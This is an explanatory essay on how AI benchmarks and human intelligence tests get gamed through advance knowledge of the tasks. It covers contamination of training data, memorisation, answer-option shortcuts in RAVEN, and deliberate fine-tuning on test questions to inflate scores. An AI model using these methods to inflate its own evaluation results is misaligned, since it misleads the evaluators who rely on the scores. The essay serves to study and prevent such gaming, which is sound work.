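# Gaming benchmarks and intelligence tests whose tasks are known in advance, and how to prevent it

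## What a test score shows, and why it matters who knew the tasks

Gaming a test of ability means raising the score without raising the ability that the score should indicate. Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) can be gamed whenever a system's developers know the tasks in advance. They can work out the solutions themselves and write them into the program, or train the system on the tasks or on close copies. They can also make many attempts and publish the best one. This need not be dishonest, since a team that studies a popular test to do better on it will routinely do some of these things. Designers of intelligence tests for people worry similarly about candidates who practise, but a machine also has a developer, who may have done the hard part of the work before the test begins.

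Most AI testing uses *benchmarks*, which are fixed collections of tasks with known correct answers and a rule for scoring responses. MNIST, an old and famous benchmark, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. The program has to name each digit, and its score is the share it gets right. Developers fit their system to a *training set* of examples and score it on a *test set* of different ones. If the organisers keep the test tasks from the developers as well as from the training process, those tasks form a *held-out set*, or private set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this arrangement to DARPA, the research agency of the US military. DARPA had paid for years of research on machine translation and object recognition that promised a lot, and in the late 1980s it wanted a way to tell whether anyone had made progress.

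Today's language models rarely take a test without a *harness*, the software that supplies their instructions, tools and memory during the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, tests the harness and the model together. The score therefore reflects both, and a developer can put knowledge of the tasks into either.

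### From the tested tasks to the untested ones

Nobody needs a machine to read the digits in MNIST, since people have already labelled them all. The interest lies in other digits, so the score matters only as evidence about tasks outside the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what this inference requires. Let $f$ be the model and $D_e$ the test set, with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, and let $\ell$ measure how wrong a response is. The test yields the *empirical error*, an average over the items in the set:

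$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

What one wants is the *expected error*, the average over the whole population from which the items came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

A model's test score is a good estimate of its performance on the wider distribution of tasks if the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from that distribution, and there are enough of them.

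Advance knowledge of the tasks undermines the independence of the test items from the model. A program that stores the answers to the test and guesses at everything else has an empirical error of zero, but its expected error is close to that of a guesser. No increase in the size of the test will expose the difference if the program has the new answers too. Milder dependence need not ruin the estimate, but it can widen the margin of error considerably, so a trustworthy result requires a larger test.

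*New Report* (2026) from the US standards agency NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who saw only the ranking could have mistaken a better score on those particular questions for better performance on similar questions in general.

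So far, this supports conclusions only about "similar questions". People usually want to make broader claims, such as that a model is good at recognising images or at reasoning, and for those they need evidence that the score would hold up on other tests of the same ability. The best-studied case is ImageNet, for years the leading benchmark in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues built a new version of the test by following the original procedure, then ran well-known models on the new images. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Because the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models, Recht and colleagues attributed it to slight differences in how the two sets of images were produced, rather than to years of fitting models to the old test. On other image collections, scores also dropped sharply while the ranking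 stayed stable. On this evidence, ImageNet scores are a fair guide to which of two models is better, but they don't reliably predict how often either will be right on other images.

*Construct validity* is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, treats it as crucial for abstract abilities such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. One check is to see how scores on different tests correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if results on one mathematics benchmark correlate no better with results on another than with results on geography trivia, it is hard to claim that either measures anything mathematical. Benchmark builders have been slow to adopt even basic precautions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures,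 reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### New to whom?

A test records *skill*, which is how well a system performs on one task. From that, people want to infer *ability*, which is the capacity to acquire skill across many tasks, including new ones. Intelligence tests for people are meant to measure ability, and they rely on the test-taker not having practised the tasks.

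François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this assumption is ambiguous for a machine, because a situation can be new in two senses. *System-centric generalization* means handling situations that the system itself has not met before. *Developer-aware generalization* means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

His example is a program that sorts images into classes. If an engineer fits a learning algorithm to a set of labelled images, its error on other images measures system-centric generalization, which is what statisticians mean by generalization. If the engineer instead looks through the same images and writes classification rules by hand, the program has learned from no data, so in the system-centric sense every image is new to it, including those the engineer used to write the rules. Those images should count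 as seen, and only other images can test the program. Developer-aware generalization counts them this way by treating the engineer as part of the system.

The distinction reaches well beyond hand-written rules. A benchmark can keep every test item out of the training data and still consist of tasks whose kind the developers know perfectly well. Lengthening the list does not cure this. Chollet objected to the multi-task benchmarks of the time, such as the language test GLUE, because developers knew all the tasks in advance and could prepare for each of them. In his view such a battery still measures skills, only more of them. (His own test, ARC, grew out of this objection.)

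What success on a test can show also depends on how new the tasks are, and Chollet grades generalization by that novelty. The lowest grade is no generalization. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalize to. *Local generalization* is handling new examples of a known task after training on many others, as when a classifier trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. *Broad generalization* is handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. A robot that could make coffee in a kitchen it had never seen would have it. *Extreme generalization* is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and perhaps some other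 animals. Even a very high score on new cat photographs is evidence only of local generalization.

### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know by supplying it with *priors* or *experience*. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts to learn the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

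It is easy to recognise when a high score comes from priors, the knowledge a developer builds into a program. An engineer studies a type of question from an intelligence test, works out a method for answering it and writes that method as a program. The program then answers such questions well, but only the engineer used intelligence, and nobody expects the program to handle a different type of question.

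Experience is more deceptive, because a system that learns from data appears to be doing the work itself. Chollet's counterexample is a lookup table that stores situations, each paired with a good response. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and returns its response. This is a learning system, and it generalizes a little if we assume that a stored response remains correct for any situation within some small distance of the stored one. That distance depends on how the table measures similarity, and adding data does not increase it. More data instead covers more situations, and once every situation that can arise is close enough to a stored one, the table is always right. Chollet calls this *dense sampling*. It is possible in principle for any video game, because a computer can generate unlimited examples, but the stored responses are no longer a guide if the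 rules change.

The table can pass an honest test. If testers draw thousands of new situations at random from the same game and keep them out of the table, all three statistical conditions hold, and the score is a sound basis for predicting performance in further situations from that game. The error is to take mastery of the game for an ability that would serve in other games. When a program has stolen answers, even the first inference fails, because its score is no guide to how it would do on the next question of the same kind. Secrecy protects against stolen answers, but protecting against dense sampling requires tasks of an unfamiliar kind, or an account of how much knowledge and training went into the result, which Chollet's formal measure of intelligence is meant to supply.

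### Chess and Dota 2

In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed abilities that chess involves, including planning, evaluation, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. Many thought a machine would need all of these to play well, so they hoped that building one would show how general thinking works. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) credit a chess search engine on a single chip, massively parallel hardware, a complex function for evaluating positions and a database of grandmaster games. Most of these are knowledge about chess or equipment for searching through possible moves. Chollet argues that humans use Newell's general abilities to play chess, but that chess does not require them, so a machine can learn to play well without gaining those abilities. Deep Blue's win therefore revealed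 little about how general thinking works.

OpenAI Five, a later attempt, relied far more on learning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, by two games to nil in April 2019. It had learned by playing against itself over ten months, which Chollet puts at 45,000 years of play. It also had built-in priors, such as hand-written scripts that decided the order in which characters bought items, and it could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

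Chollet called the program very brittle, saying that players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. The published figures only weakly support that claim. Berner and colleagues report that the program won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, and that 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Some teams must have won more than once, so a few may well have found a weakness. The program's wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, but it still won about 99% of the rest.

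The way the team maintained the program is a better argument for Chollet's conclusion. Whenever the publisher changed the game, or the team extended what the program could see and do, engineers transferred the old network into a modified one and continued training. They did this more than twenty times. By contrast, Chollet notes, a strong human player can play well with a new character on the first try. Broad generalization means handling such changes without further human help, and a match against champions at a fixed version of the game cannot test for it.

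Berner and colleagues could reply that they hoped the method would carry over. They conjecture that it would solve any two-team, zero-sum game of this continuous kind that computers can simulate in large numbers. Chollet's framework allows this reply, because it treats the training procedure as the candidate for intelligence and the finished network as its product. But the evidence then has to come from running the procedure on games its developers did not have in mind, and from measuring how much engineering each game takes.

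### The same score from a person and from a program

In people, skill at chess is a fairly good sign of general ability. No one is born knowing chess, so a good player must have learned it within part of a lifetime, using faculties that could also have learned many other things. The hope that chess would reveal intelligence in machines rested on the same inference. Chollet observes that it does not hold for a program, which may have acquired its skill in a different way. He uses this to answer an old complaint, which the historian Pamela McCorduck called the "AI effect", that critics stop calling each feat "thinking" as soon as a machine performs it. On his account the critics have a point, because the intelligence was in the process by which researchers produced the chess program.

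Even with people, the inference weakens as practice increases. *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel's interview with one of the researchers behind OpenAI Five, compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for about 100 and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says current models resemble the first student "but even more", because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations. This analogy is not a measurement, but it illustrates the usually unstated assumption that the candidate has done an ordinary human amount of preparation.

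### When the tested task is the goal

For many purposes, none of this is an objection. Chollet himself says that performance on a task is the right measure of success when handling that task, as specified, is all one wants. Someone who wants only a chess machine can build in as much chess knowledge as will fit. Predicting protein structure is a more important example. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that far outperformed earlier methods on CASP, a long-running benchmark for predicting the shapes of proteins. A biologist who needs a structure does not mind that the program can do nothing else, so building in chemistry or training on every known structure is good engineering.

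Specialising in a task still differs from memorising the test. Biologists need the protein structures that nobody has worked out yet, so a program that had only stored the CASP answers would be useless to them. Test items must therefore be independent of the model here as much as anywhere. The task's specification also has to be complete. Chollet mentions that winning entries on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, are often fitted so closely to the contest that nobody can deploy them on the real problem behind it. Nobody can write the full specification for a household robot or a self-driving car in advance, because much of the job consists of situations that its designers did not think of.

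## Human intelligence tests taken by practised people and by purpose-built programs

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how practice affects people's scores on intelligence tests, and programmers have been writing software to take the same kinds of test since the early 1960s.

### How an intelligence test gets its scale

Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, describe how tests are usually developed. Developers define the trait they want to measure, choose a type of question and set out the mental steps they think a person needs to answer it. Trained writers then produce the questions, called *items*, one at a time. Independent experts review each item for accuracy and fairness, and send it back if it needs revision. Items that pass review go to a field trial, where real test-takers' answers show how hard each one is.

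A count of correct answers means nothing by itself. To give it a meaning, the publisher has a large sample of the population take the test under standard conditions, and reports later scores by where they would fall in that sample. This is called *norming*. The IQ scale puts the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. If $x$ is a new test-taker's raw score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sample, then

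$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 84% of people score below an IQ of 115 and about 98% score below 130.

An IQ is therefore a comparison with the people in the norm sample, and it is fair only if the new test-taker is about as familiar with the items as they were. Most of them had never seen the items and had no reason to rehearse. Rehearsal raises $x$ but leaves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ unchanged, and the resulting IQ does not distinguish the effect of rehearsal from ability.

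Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven first published in 1938, is the test that AI researchers have borrowed most. *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices* (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix item as usually a grid of three rows and three columns, filled with abstract symbols that follow hidden rules. For example, the black rectangles in the first two cells of a row may add up to those in the third. The last cell is empty, and the test-taker has to work out the rules and find what belongs there, in most versions by choosing from printed options. Harder items combine several rules. Since the items require no vocabulary and little schooling, psychologists use them as a convenient proxy for general reasoning ability.

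A matrix tests reasoning only if the test-taker has to discover its rules. Weber and colleagues mention two ways to avoid some of that work. Test-takers can eliminate answer options one by one without understanding the matrix. And because each rule traditionally appears only once in an item, test-takers who have found some of the rules can assume that the others are different. Someone who has already learned the short list of rules that matrix writers use would have even less to discover.

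### What practice and coaching add

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) pooled 50 studies of people who took cognitive ability tests more than once, with 134,436 participants in 107 samples. Scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. The rise was larger when people took the identical form again and when they had coaching in between. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies with 153,185 participants, followed the gains over as many as four sittings, and found no further improvement after the third.

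Sommer and Arendasy collect results from several such meta-analyses. The last column of the table gives their figures converted to IQ points, with a standard deviation of 15.

| What the test-taker did | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only how the test works | negligible | about 0 |
| Took an alternate form as the retest | 0.22 to 0.23 | about 3 |
| Took the identical form again | 0.37 to 0.42 | about 6 |
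| Practised on sample items | 0.22 to 0.40 | 3 to 6 |
| Had coaching from an instructor | 0.33 to 0.64 | 5 to 10 |

An alternate form of a test has different items of equal difficulty, so remembering answers doesn't help. Even so, more than half of the retest gain remains. Sommer and Arendasy add that when the new items differ from the old ones only in surface features, people often gain almost as much as they would on the identical test. People mostly carry over a method of solving that type of item, so a test writer who changes the shapes but keeps the rules removes very little of the advantage.

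Individual studies can find much larger gains. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times on a broad battery and found a gain of about 10 IQ points per retest, largest for memory tasks and smallest for creativity. At that rate, an average person would score about 121 at the third sitting, higher than about nine in ten people in an unpractised norm sample. The rate of improvement did not differ significantly between people or depend on their first scores. If everyone gains equally, a retest still ranks people correctly but overstates their IQs. However, Sommer and Arendasy report that people of higher general ability gain more.

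*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, another meta-analysis, lists three possible causes of such gains: a real increase in the ability, less interference from things the test is not meant to measure, and skills or strategies specific to the test. The evidence favours the third. People who practise matrices do get better at matrices, but with little or no increase in ability. Sommer and Arendasy cite a long series of studies in which gains from retesting, practice and coaching did not extend to broader abilities. They prefer the explanation that people try out different methods on the easier items, where they have attention to spare, and gradually settle on those that work. In one experiment, eye tracking showed people switching to more efficient methods after a tutorial.

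Sommer and Arendasy report that when test-takers memorise items and pass them on, the items become easier and separate strong from weak candidates less well, and the test may depend more on long-term memory.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery and a Navy pilot test

The US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) mainly for career counselling. In the 1980s, officials proposed to make it the centre of a national system for referring job-seekers to employers. In a 1989 review, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, warned that such a system would create a market for coaching schools and manuals, and that the test could not withstand them. The warning appears in the chapter *Problematic Features of the GATB*.

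Only two forms of the test were in use, and there had been only four in forty years. The US military, by comparison, introduced three new forms of its own aptitude test every four years, and the major college admission tests had new forms every year. Anyone could also fairly easily become a certified user and obtain a copy. In the studies the committee reviewed, people who repeated the same form gained about a third of a standard deviation on the cognitive parts, and those who took an alternate form gained about a fifth. On manual dexterity, the same-form gain was nearly a full standard deviation. The committee regarded these practice effects as a lower bound on what intensive coaching might achieve, but it found only one study of coaching, which involved young men with intellectual disabilities and covered only the physical tasks.

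Test-takers could also use a cruder trick on the battery, which was to mark answers at random. One part shows 150 pairs of names and allows six minutes to say whether the two names in each pair are the same. The average in the norm sample of 4,000 people was just under 47 correct. The instructions told people to avoid mistakes, but the scoring didn't penalize wrong answers, and on one form 74 of the 150 pairs were identical. Anyone fast enough to mark every pair at random, without reading the names, could expect about 75 correct answers, a higher score than more than 98% of the norm sample achieved. The committee calculated that randomly marking unfinished items on four other parts would add roughly one standard deviation. Most test-takers in its data left the later items blank, so the norms were sound as long as test-takers weren't told about the trick.

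It recommended more forms, tight control over access and less time pressure. According to the O*NET Center's *Development of General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) Forms E and F*, the next two forms were meant to be less rushed and less open to coaching.

Coyne, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing*, studied a test taken by many well-prepared applicants. Candidates for US Navy pilot training take a battery that includes the Direction Orientation Task, which is meant to measure spatial ability. Each item shows an aircraft's heading on a map and the view from its camera, with four car parks around a building, and asks the candidate to pick out one of them, such as the southern one. The task has only 48 items, one for each combination of 12 headings and four car parks, and every candidate sees all of them. Candidates can also answer by arithmetic, without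 picturing anything. If the heading is 120 degrees and the target is to the south, at 180, they subtract 120 from 180 and look 60 degrees round from the top of the picture.

In a laboratory, Coyne and colleagues retested 307 flight students on a spatial task they had already taken for selection by the Navy. The students' laboratory and selection scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The laboratory scores correlated with two other aviation tests of spatial ability (0.42 and 0.52) and with ground school grades (0.26), but the selection scores correlated with none of these. The task had helped predict training results when the Navy first adopted it in 2013. Coyne and colleagues suspect that candidates have since learned the items and shortcuts from unofficial practice material. When the Navy introduced a replacement task in 2023, a practice version appeared in a test-preparation app within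 three weeks.

The researchers did not measure how much anyone had practised, and there are other possible reasons for the missing correlation. All the students had already passed selection, and their official scores were bunched near the maximum, with half the spread of the laboratory scores. The students had also met the task before they came to the laboratory, so the researchers expected the laboratory version to fail too, but it did not. Perhaps people used the shortcuts when their careers depended on the result, but did not bother with them or no longer remembered them in the laboratory.

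This seems to conflict with Sommer and Arendasy, who report that preparation generally doesn't change how a test relates to the broader abilities behind it. Both can be right, because ordinary practice makes people more efficient at the kind of thinking the test requires, so their ranking stays roughly the same. A shortcut such as the subtraction replaces that thinking, and the score may then no longer measure the ability.

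### Programs written for the test

A programmer can build the shortcut into a program from the start. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (1964) describes one of the first such programs, ANALOGY, which Thomas Evans wrote as a doctoral student at MIT. The puzzles, taken from tests for American college students, have the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" Suppose that A is a square with a small triangle inside it, B is the square alone, and C is a circle with a dot inside it. The possible answers include an empty circle and a dot by itself. ANALOGY would proceed roughly as follows.

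1. Evans types in a description of each figure as a set of points, lines and curves. The program never receives a picture.
2. The program divides each figure into objects and works out how they are related, using a fixed stock of relations such as *inside*, *above* and *left of*. It also checks whether rotating, reflecting or resizing one object would turn it into another.
3. It matches the objects in A with those in B and states the difference as a rule: the triangle, which was inside the square, disappears, and the square stays as it was.
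4. It tries to apply the rule to C and each possible answer, dropping any detail that does not fit. For the empty circle, only the names of the shapes have to go. For the dot by itself, the program must also give up the detail that the object that disappeared was the inner one.
5. It chooses the answer that lets it keep the most detailed rule, which here is the empty circle.

The program carried out steps 2 to 5 without help, even for puzzles that Evans had not used while writing it, so its successes are system-centric generalization. But a person who meets such a puzzle for the first time has to realise that *inside* matters and line thickness does not, that the change consists of removing, adding or transforming objects, and that the best analogy is the one that preserves the most. Evans had worked all this out beforehand and written it into the program. It could not have solved a puzzle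 that depended on a relation outside its stock until he added that relation.

In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Carpenter, Just and Shell used built-in knowledge for a different purpose, to explain why some people do better than others on Raven's matrices. They recorded students' eye movements and spoken reasoning, and concluded that five types of rule accounted for nearly all the items. In the simplest, a feature stays constant along a row, and in another it increases or decreases from cell to cell. They then wrote two programs. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 items, about as many as the average students, and BETTERAVEN solved 32, about as many as the best. BETTERAVEN could handle the most abstract type of rule, and it kept track of its goals, which let it work through items that combined several rules. Weber and colleagues still cite this work for the claim that matrices partly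 test how well people manage goals.

The researchers coded descriptions of the figures by hand for both programs, and built in rule types they had identified by studying the test. This did not harm their study, which asked what separates a good solver from an average one, because knowledge that both programs share cannot explain a difference between them. But the same score of 32 out of 34 would be poor evidence that a machine can reason, because for a person much of the difficulty lies in finding out what kinds of rule there are.

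*A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines, written to show how little a respectable IQ score requires. The program recognised common question formats, such as number series, and applied a routine to each. It averaged 96 on twelve published tests, close to the human mean, but its scores varied widely. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests from books by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and 59, 60 and 84 on three tests from websites. A psychologist would suspect a mistake if a person scored 108 on one test and 60 on the next, but such swings are natural for a program that can answer only some question formats.

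The programmers in these three cases knew what they had put in, but the shortcut in the next case came as a surprise. Zhang and colleagues (2019) published *RAVEN*, a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrices for training and testing neural networks, each with eight possible answers. Their software made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer, such as its shape, size or shade. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong ones might include a large black square, a small black triangle and a large grey triangle. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so anyone who picks the most common value of each attribute arrives at the right answer without looking at the matrix.

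Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained networks on the answer choices alone. Guessing would be right one time in eight, but the networks did far better, and one did about as well as networks given the whole puzzle. When Hu and colleagues rebuilt the answer choices so that no option stood out, the networks given only the choices fell to about the level of guessing. A network trained on the original set might still have learned some of the rules, but its score could not show whether it had. Choosing from the options alone is the machine version of the elimination strategy that Weber and colleagues describe. Their remedy for people is to offer no options, so that test-takers have to build the missing cell from a kit of symbols.

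### The argument over IQ tests for machines

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003), Bringsjord and Schimanski argued for "Psychometric AI", whose goal is to build systems that do well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. ANALOGY would not meet this goal because it could handle only one type of puzzle, and the effort of writing a separate program for every test might well push researchers towards something more general. But the established tests form a finite, published list, so Chollet's complaint about multi-task benchmarks would apply here too.

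Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, published *A Challenge to Watson* in 2011, just after IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* He offered to assemble, with other intelligence researchers, a unique battery of tests that would give Watson a real IQ. He proposed a lower level, where the programmers could prepare for the types of test, and a higher level, where Watson would have to handle tests they had not programmed it for. The higher level amounts to asking for developer-aware generalization.

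Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied with *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012). They agreed that IQ tests were a better guide than chess or quiz shows, but Sanghi and Dowe's short program had already passed several. At worst, they suggested, an IQ test would work like a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would test something that machines of the day happened to do badly, and lose its value once somebody programmed a machine to do it. They also objected that psychologists choose items and decide how hard they are by giving them to people. The same items might not be equally hard for a machine, or go together with the same other abilities. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to derive tests from the mathematics of information instead, so that an item's difficulty would not depend on who takes it.

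The first objection applies mainly to Detterman's lower level, since Sanghi and Dowe knew the test formats when they wrote their program. The objection about norms applies to both levels. Even if nobody had prepared the machine for the battery, an IQ of 120 would show only that it answered as many items as a fairly bright person, not what else it could do. For people, decades of correlations with school and work support inferring other abilities from the score, but there is no such record for a machine.

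In 2016 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reviewed about thirty programs for solving intelligence-test problems, from ANALOGY onwards, in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*. They concluded that AI still lacked general techniques for handling a variety of such problems at once. Language models have since made that conclusion out of date, because a single model can attempt vocabulary questions, number series and matrices without anyone writing a routine for them. The worry has therefore moved from the knowledge programmers build in to the material they train the model on.

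### Language models on published and unpublished items

Human norms can fit programs badly, as an early trial shows. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes a psychologist giving ChatGPT verbal parts of a standard IQ test. ChatGPT did extremely well at defining words, and got the maximum score on general knowledge and on a part that asks how two things are alike. Like skill at chess, a large vocabulary is a sign of ability in a person but not in a program that has trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

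Matrices should be less exposed to this if the items are new. The website TrackingAI compares scores on two tests, one published online by the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society, and an "offline" one of its own that it has not published. Both use a human average of 100. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. On the usual scale, those scores are ahead of about 99% and 86% of people. The gap was smaller for a later xAI model, Grok-4, which in its Expert Mode scored 136 on the public test and 126 on the offline one, according to the trade site Aigazine.

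Contamination would produce gaps like these, since the public puzzles have been on the internet for years and discussions of the answers could easily end up in training data. But the gap would measure contamination only if the two tests were equally hard for people. Checking that requires giving both to the same large group, and press reports describe no such trial. The offline items may be harder, or rely on rules that are more difficult for models. The narrower gap for the newer model could reflect better reasoning, or more training on puzzles like those in the offline set.

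Scores on the public test have kept rising. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) put Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro both at 145 in April 2026, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 141. The maximum score on the Mensa Norway test is 145, so it can no longer distinguish between the two leaders, whatever the reason for their scores. Jaš (2025) analysed both public and offline results and found that models from the latest year often scored in the top tenth of the human range, whereas earlier generations had clustered around the average. His figures come from an outside aggregator, so his analysis is not an independent replication.

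TrackingAI has given text-only models the matrices as written descriptions. Whoever writes a description has already decided that a cell contains, for example, two black squares and a diagonal line, which is the work that Evans did by hand for ANALOGY. This problem does not affect results for models that take the images directly, such as the version of GPT 5.4 Pro in the April 2026 list.

Questionnaires provide more direct evidence that models memorise tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs (2025)* examined 21 language models on four widely used psychological inventories. The models could recall items accurately, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their responses to reach a target score. None of the four inventories was an intelligence test, and a picture matrix is harder to memorise than a sentence. The result therefore shows only that published tests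 get into training data and that models can use what they learn from them.

Keeping the items secret prevents this kind of memorisation, but developers can still train a program on a dense sample of similar problems, because software like that used to create the RAVEN dataset can generate as many practice matrices as a training run can use.

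## Training a model on the test's tasks or on close copies of them

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web. In *fine-tuning*, it trains on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. *Contamination* is the presence of test tasks, answers or close copies of them in the data for either stage. The closest match to a test is its own questions with their answers. Rewordings and translations are slightly less close, followed by articles that discuss a solution, and then by new tasks of the same kind, which may share no text with the test.

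### What memorised questions add to a score

Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of some kind, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions on the test. Out of 100 questions it gets the 20 memorised ones right, plus half of the other 80, which makes 60. Its reported accuracy is 60%, but on new questions it would get 50%. If $a$ is the true accuracy and $m$ is the memorised share, the reported accuracy $r$ is

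$$r = m + (1 - m)\,a$$

and the test overstates the model's accuracy by $m(1-a)$.

Memorising helps weak models most, because a strong model would have got most of those questions right anyway. A model whose true accuracy is 90% scores 92% with the same fifth memorised. If every model has memorised the same share, the gaps between their scores shrink but their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if only one model has memorised questions. For instance, the 50% model in the example would beat an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 58%.

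The formula assumes that the memorised questions are of average difficulty for the model. The model's score stays at 50% if it could have answered all 20 without memorising them, and rises to 70% if it could have answered none. Correcting a published score also requires $m$, which outsiders seldom know.

### Exact questions with their answers

Organisers usually publish a benchmark so that anyone can use it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of new benchmarks quickly turn up in code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, where web-scraping programs collect them. A developer who excludes the official files can still train on one of these copies without meaning to. *Distillation*, which means training one model on another's output, can also pass on test answers that the other model has memorised.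 A developer who wants to climb a leaderboard can deliberately add the questions and worked answers to the fine-tuning data.

According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, OpenAI flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated when it evaluated GPT-3. They also report that Meta found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, for Llama 2. These percentages are not values of $m$, because a question can appear in a trillion words of training text without the model remembering its answer.

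Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect by contaminating models on purpose. They used six benchmarks with 1,244 questions in total, mostly competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions with long worked solutions. The clean examples came from OpenThoughts3, a public collection. For the contaminated version, they mixed about 10,000 clean examples with three copies of every benchmark question. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly, averaged over all six benchmarks and separately for three of them.

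| Fine-tuning data | Average of six | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5 | 21.7 | 34.0 | 77.5 |
| About 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks | 53.3 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 77.5 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2 | 60.0 | 37.5 | 92.5 |

Including test questions in the training data raised the average score by 10.8 points, even though the contaminated model trained on slightly fewer examples in total. Clean training raised the average further but needed nearly ninety times as much data, and the contaminated model still scored higher on Minerva Math. A developer who cares only about the score can therefore raise it with much less data by training on the test questions.

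The model trained on every question in the test, with solutions, and still got almost half of them wrong. By the formula above, it gained as much as a model would from perfectly memorising 19% of the questions. One reason is probably that it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, instead of just recalling a letter or a number, and can make mistakes along the way. Some of the training solutions were also wrong. A stronger model wrote them, and when it failed a question in all 64 attempts, which happened for about 14% of questions on the average benchmark, the researchers used one of its wrong solutions.

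In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on only half of the questions from each benchmark, and its average score rose from 38.4% to 47.2%. Four more passes of fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the gain, and the average afterwards was 47.5%. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Bordt and colleagues, who found that score inflation from contamination fades as pre-training continues. A question included early in pre-training may therefore raise a model's score less than one included in the fine-tuning data.

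The worked solutions also seem to matter more than the questions. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts questions and training strengthens whatever produced correct final answers. Wang and colleagues included test questions in this stage without showing the model any solutions. The average score was 39.7%, compared with 40.5% when none of the questions came from the test. The training runs were short, so longer practice on the test questions might still have an effect.

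Memorised answers don't help a model with different questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study in which researchers prepared a private counterpart to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had long been public. Some families of models were up to 13% less accurate on the private questions. That was the largest drop the study found, so it doesn't show how large the drop usually is.

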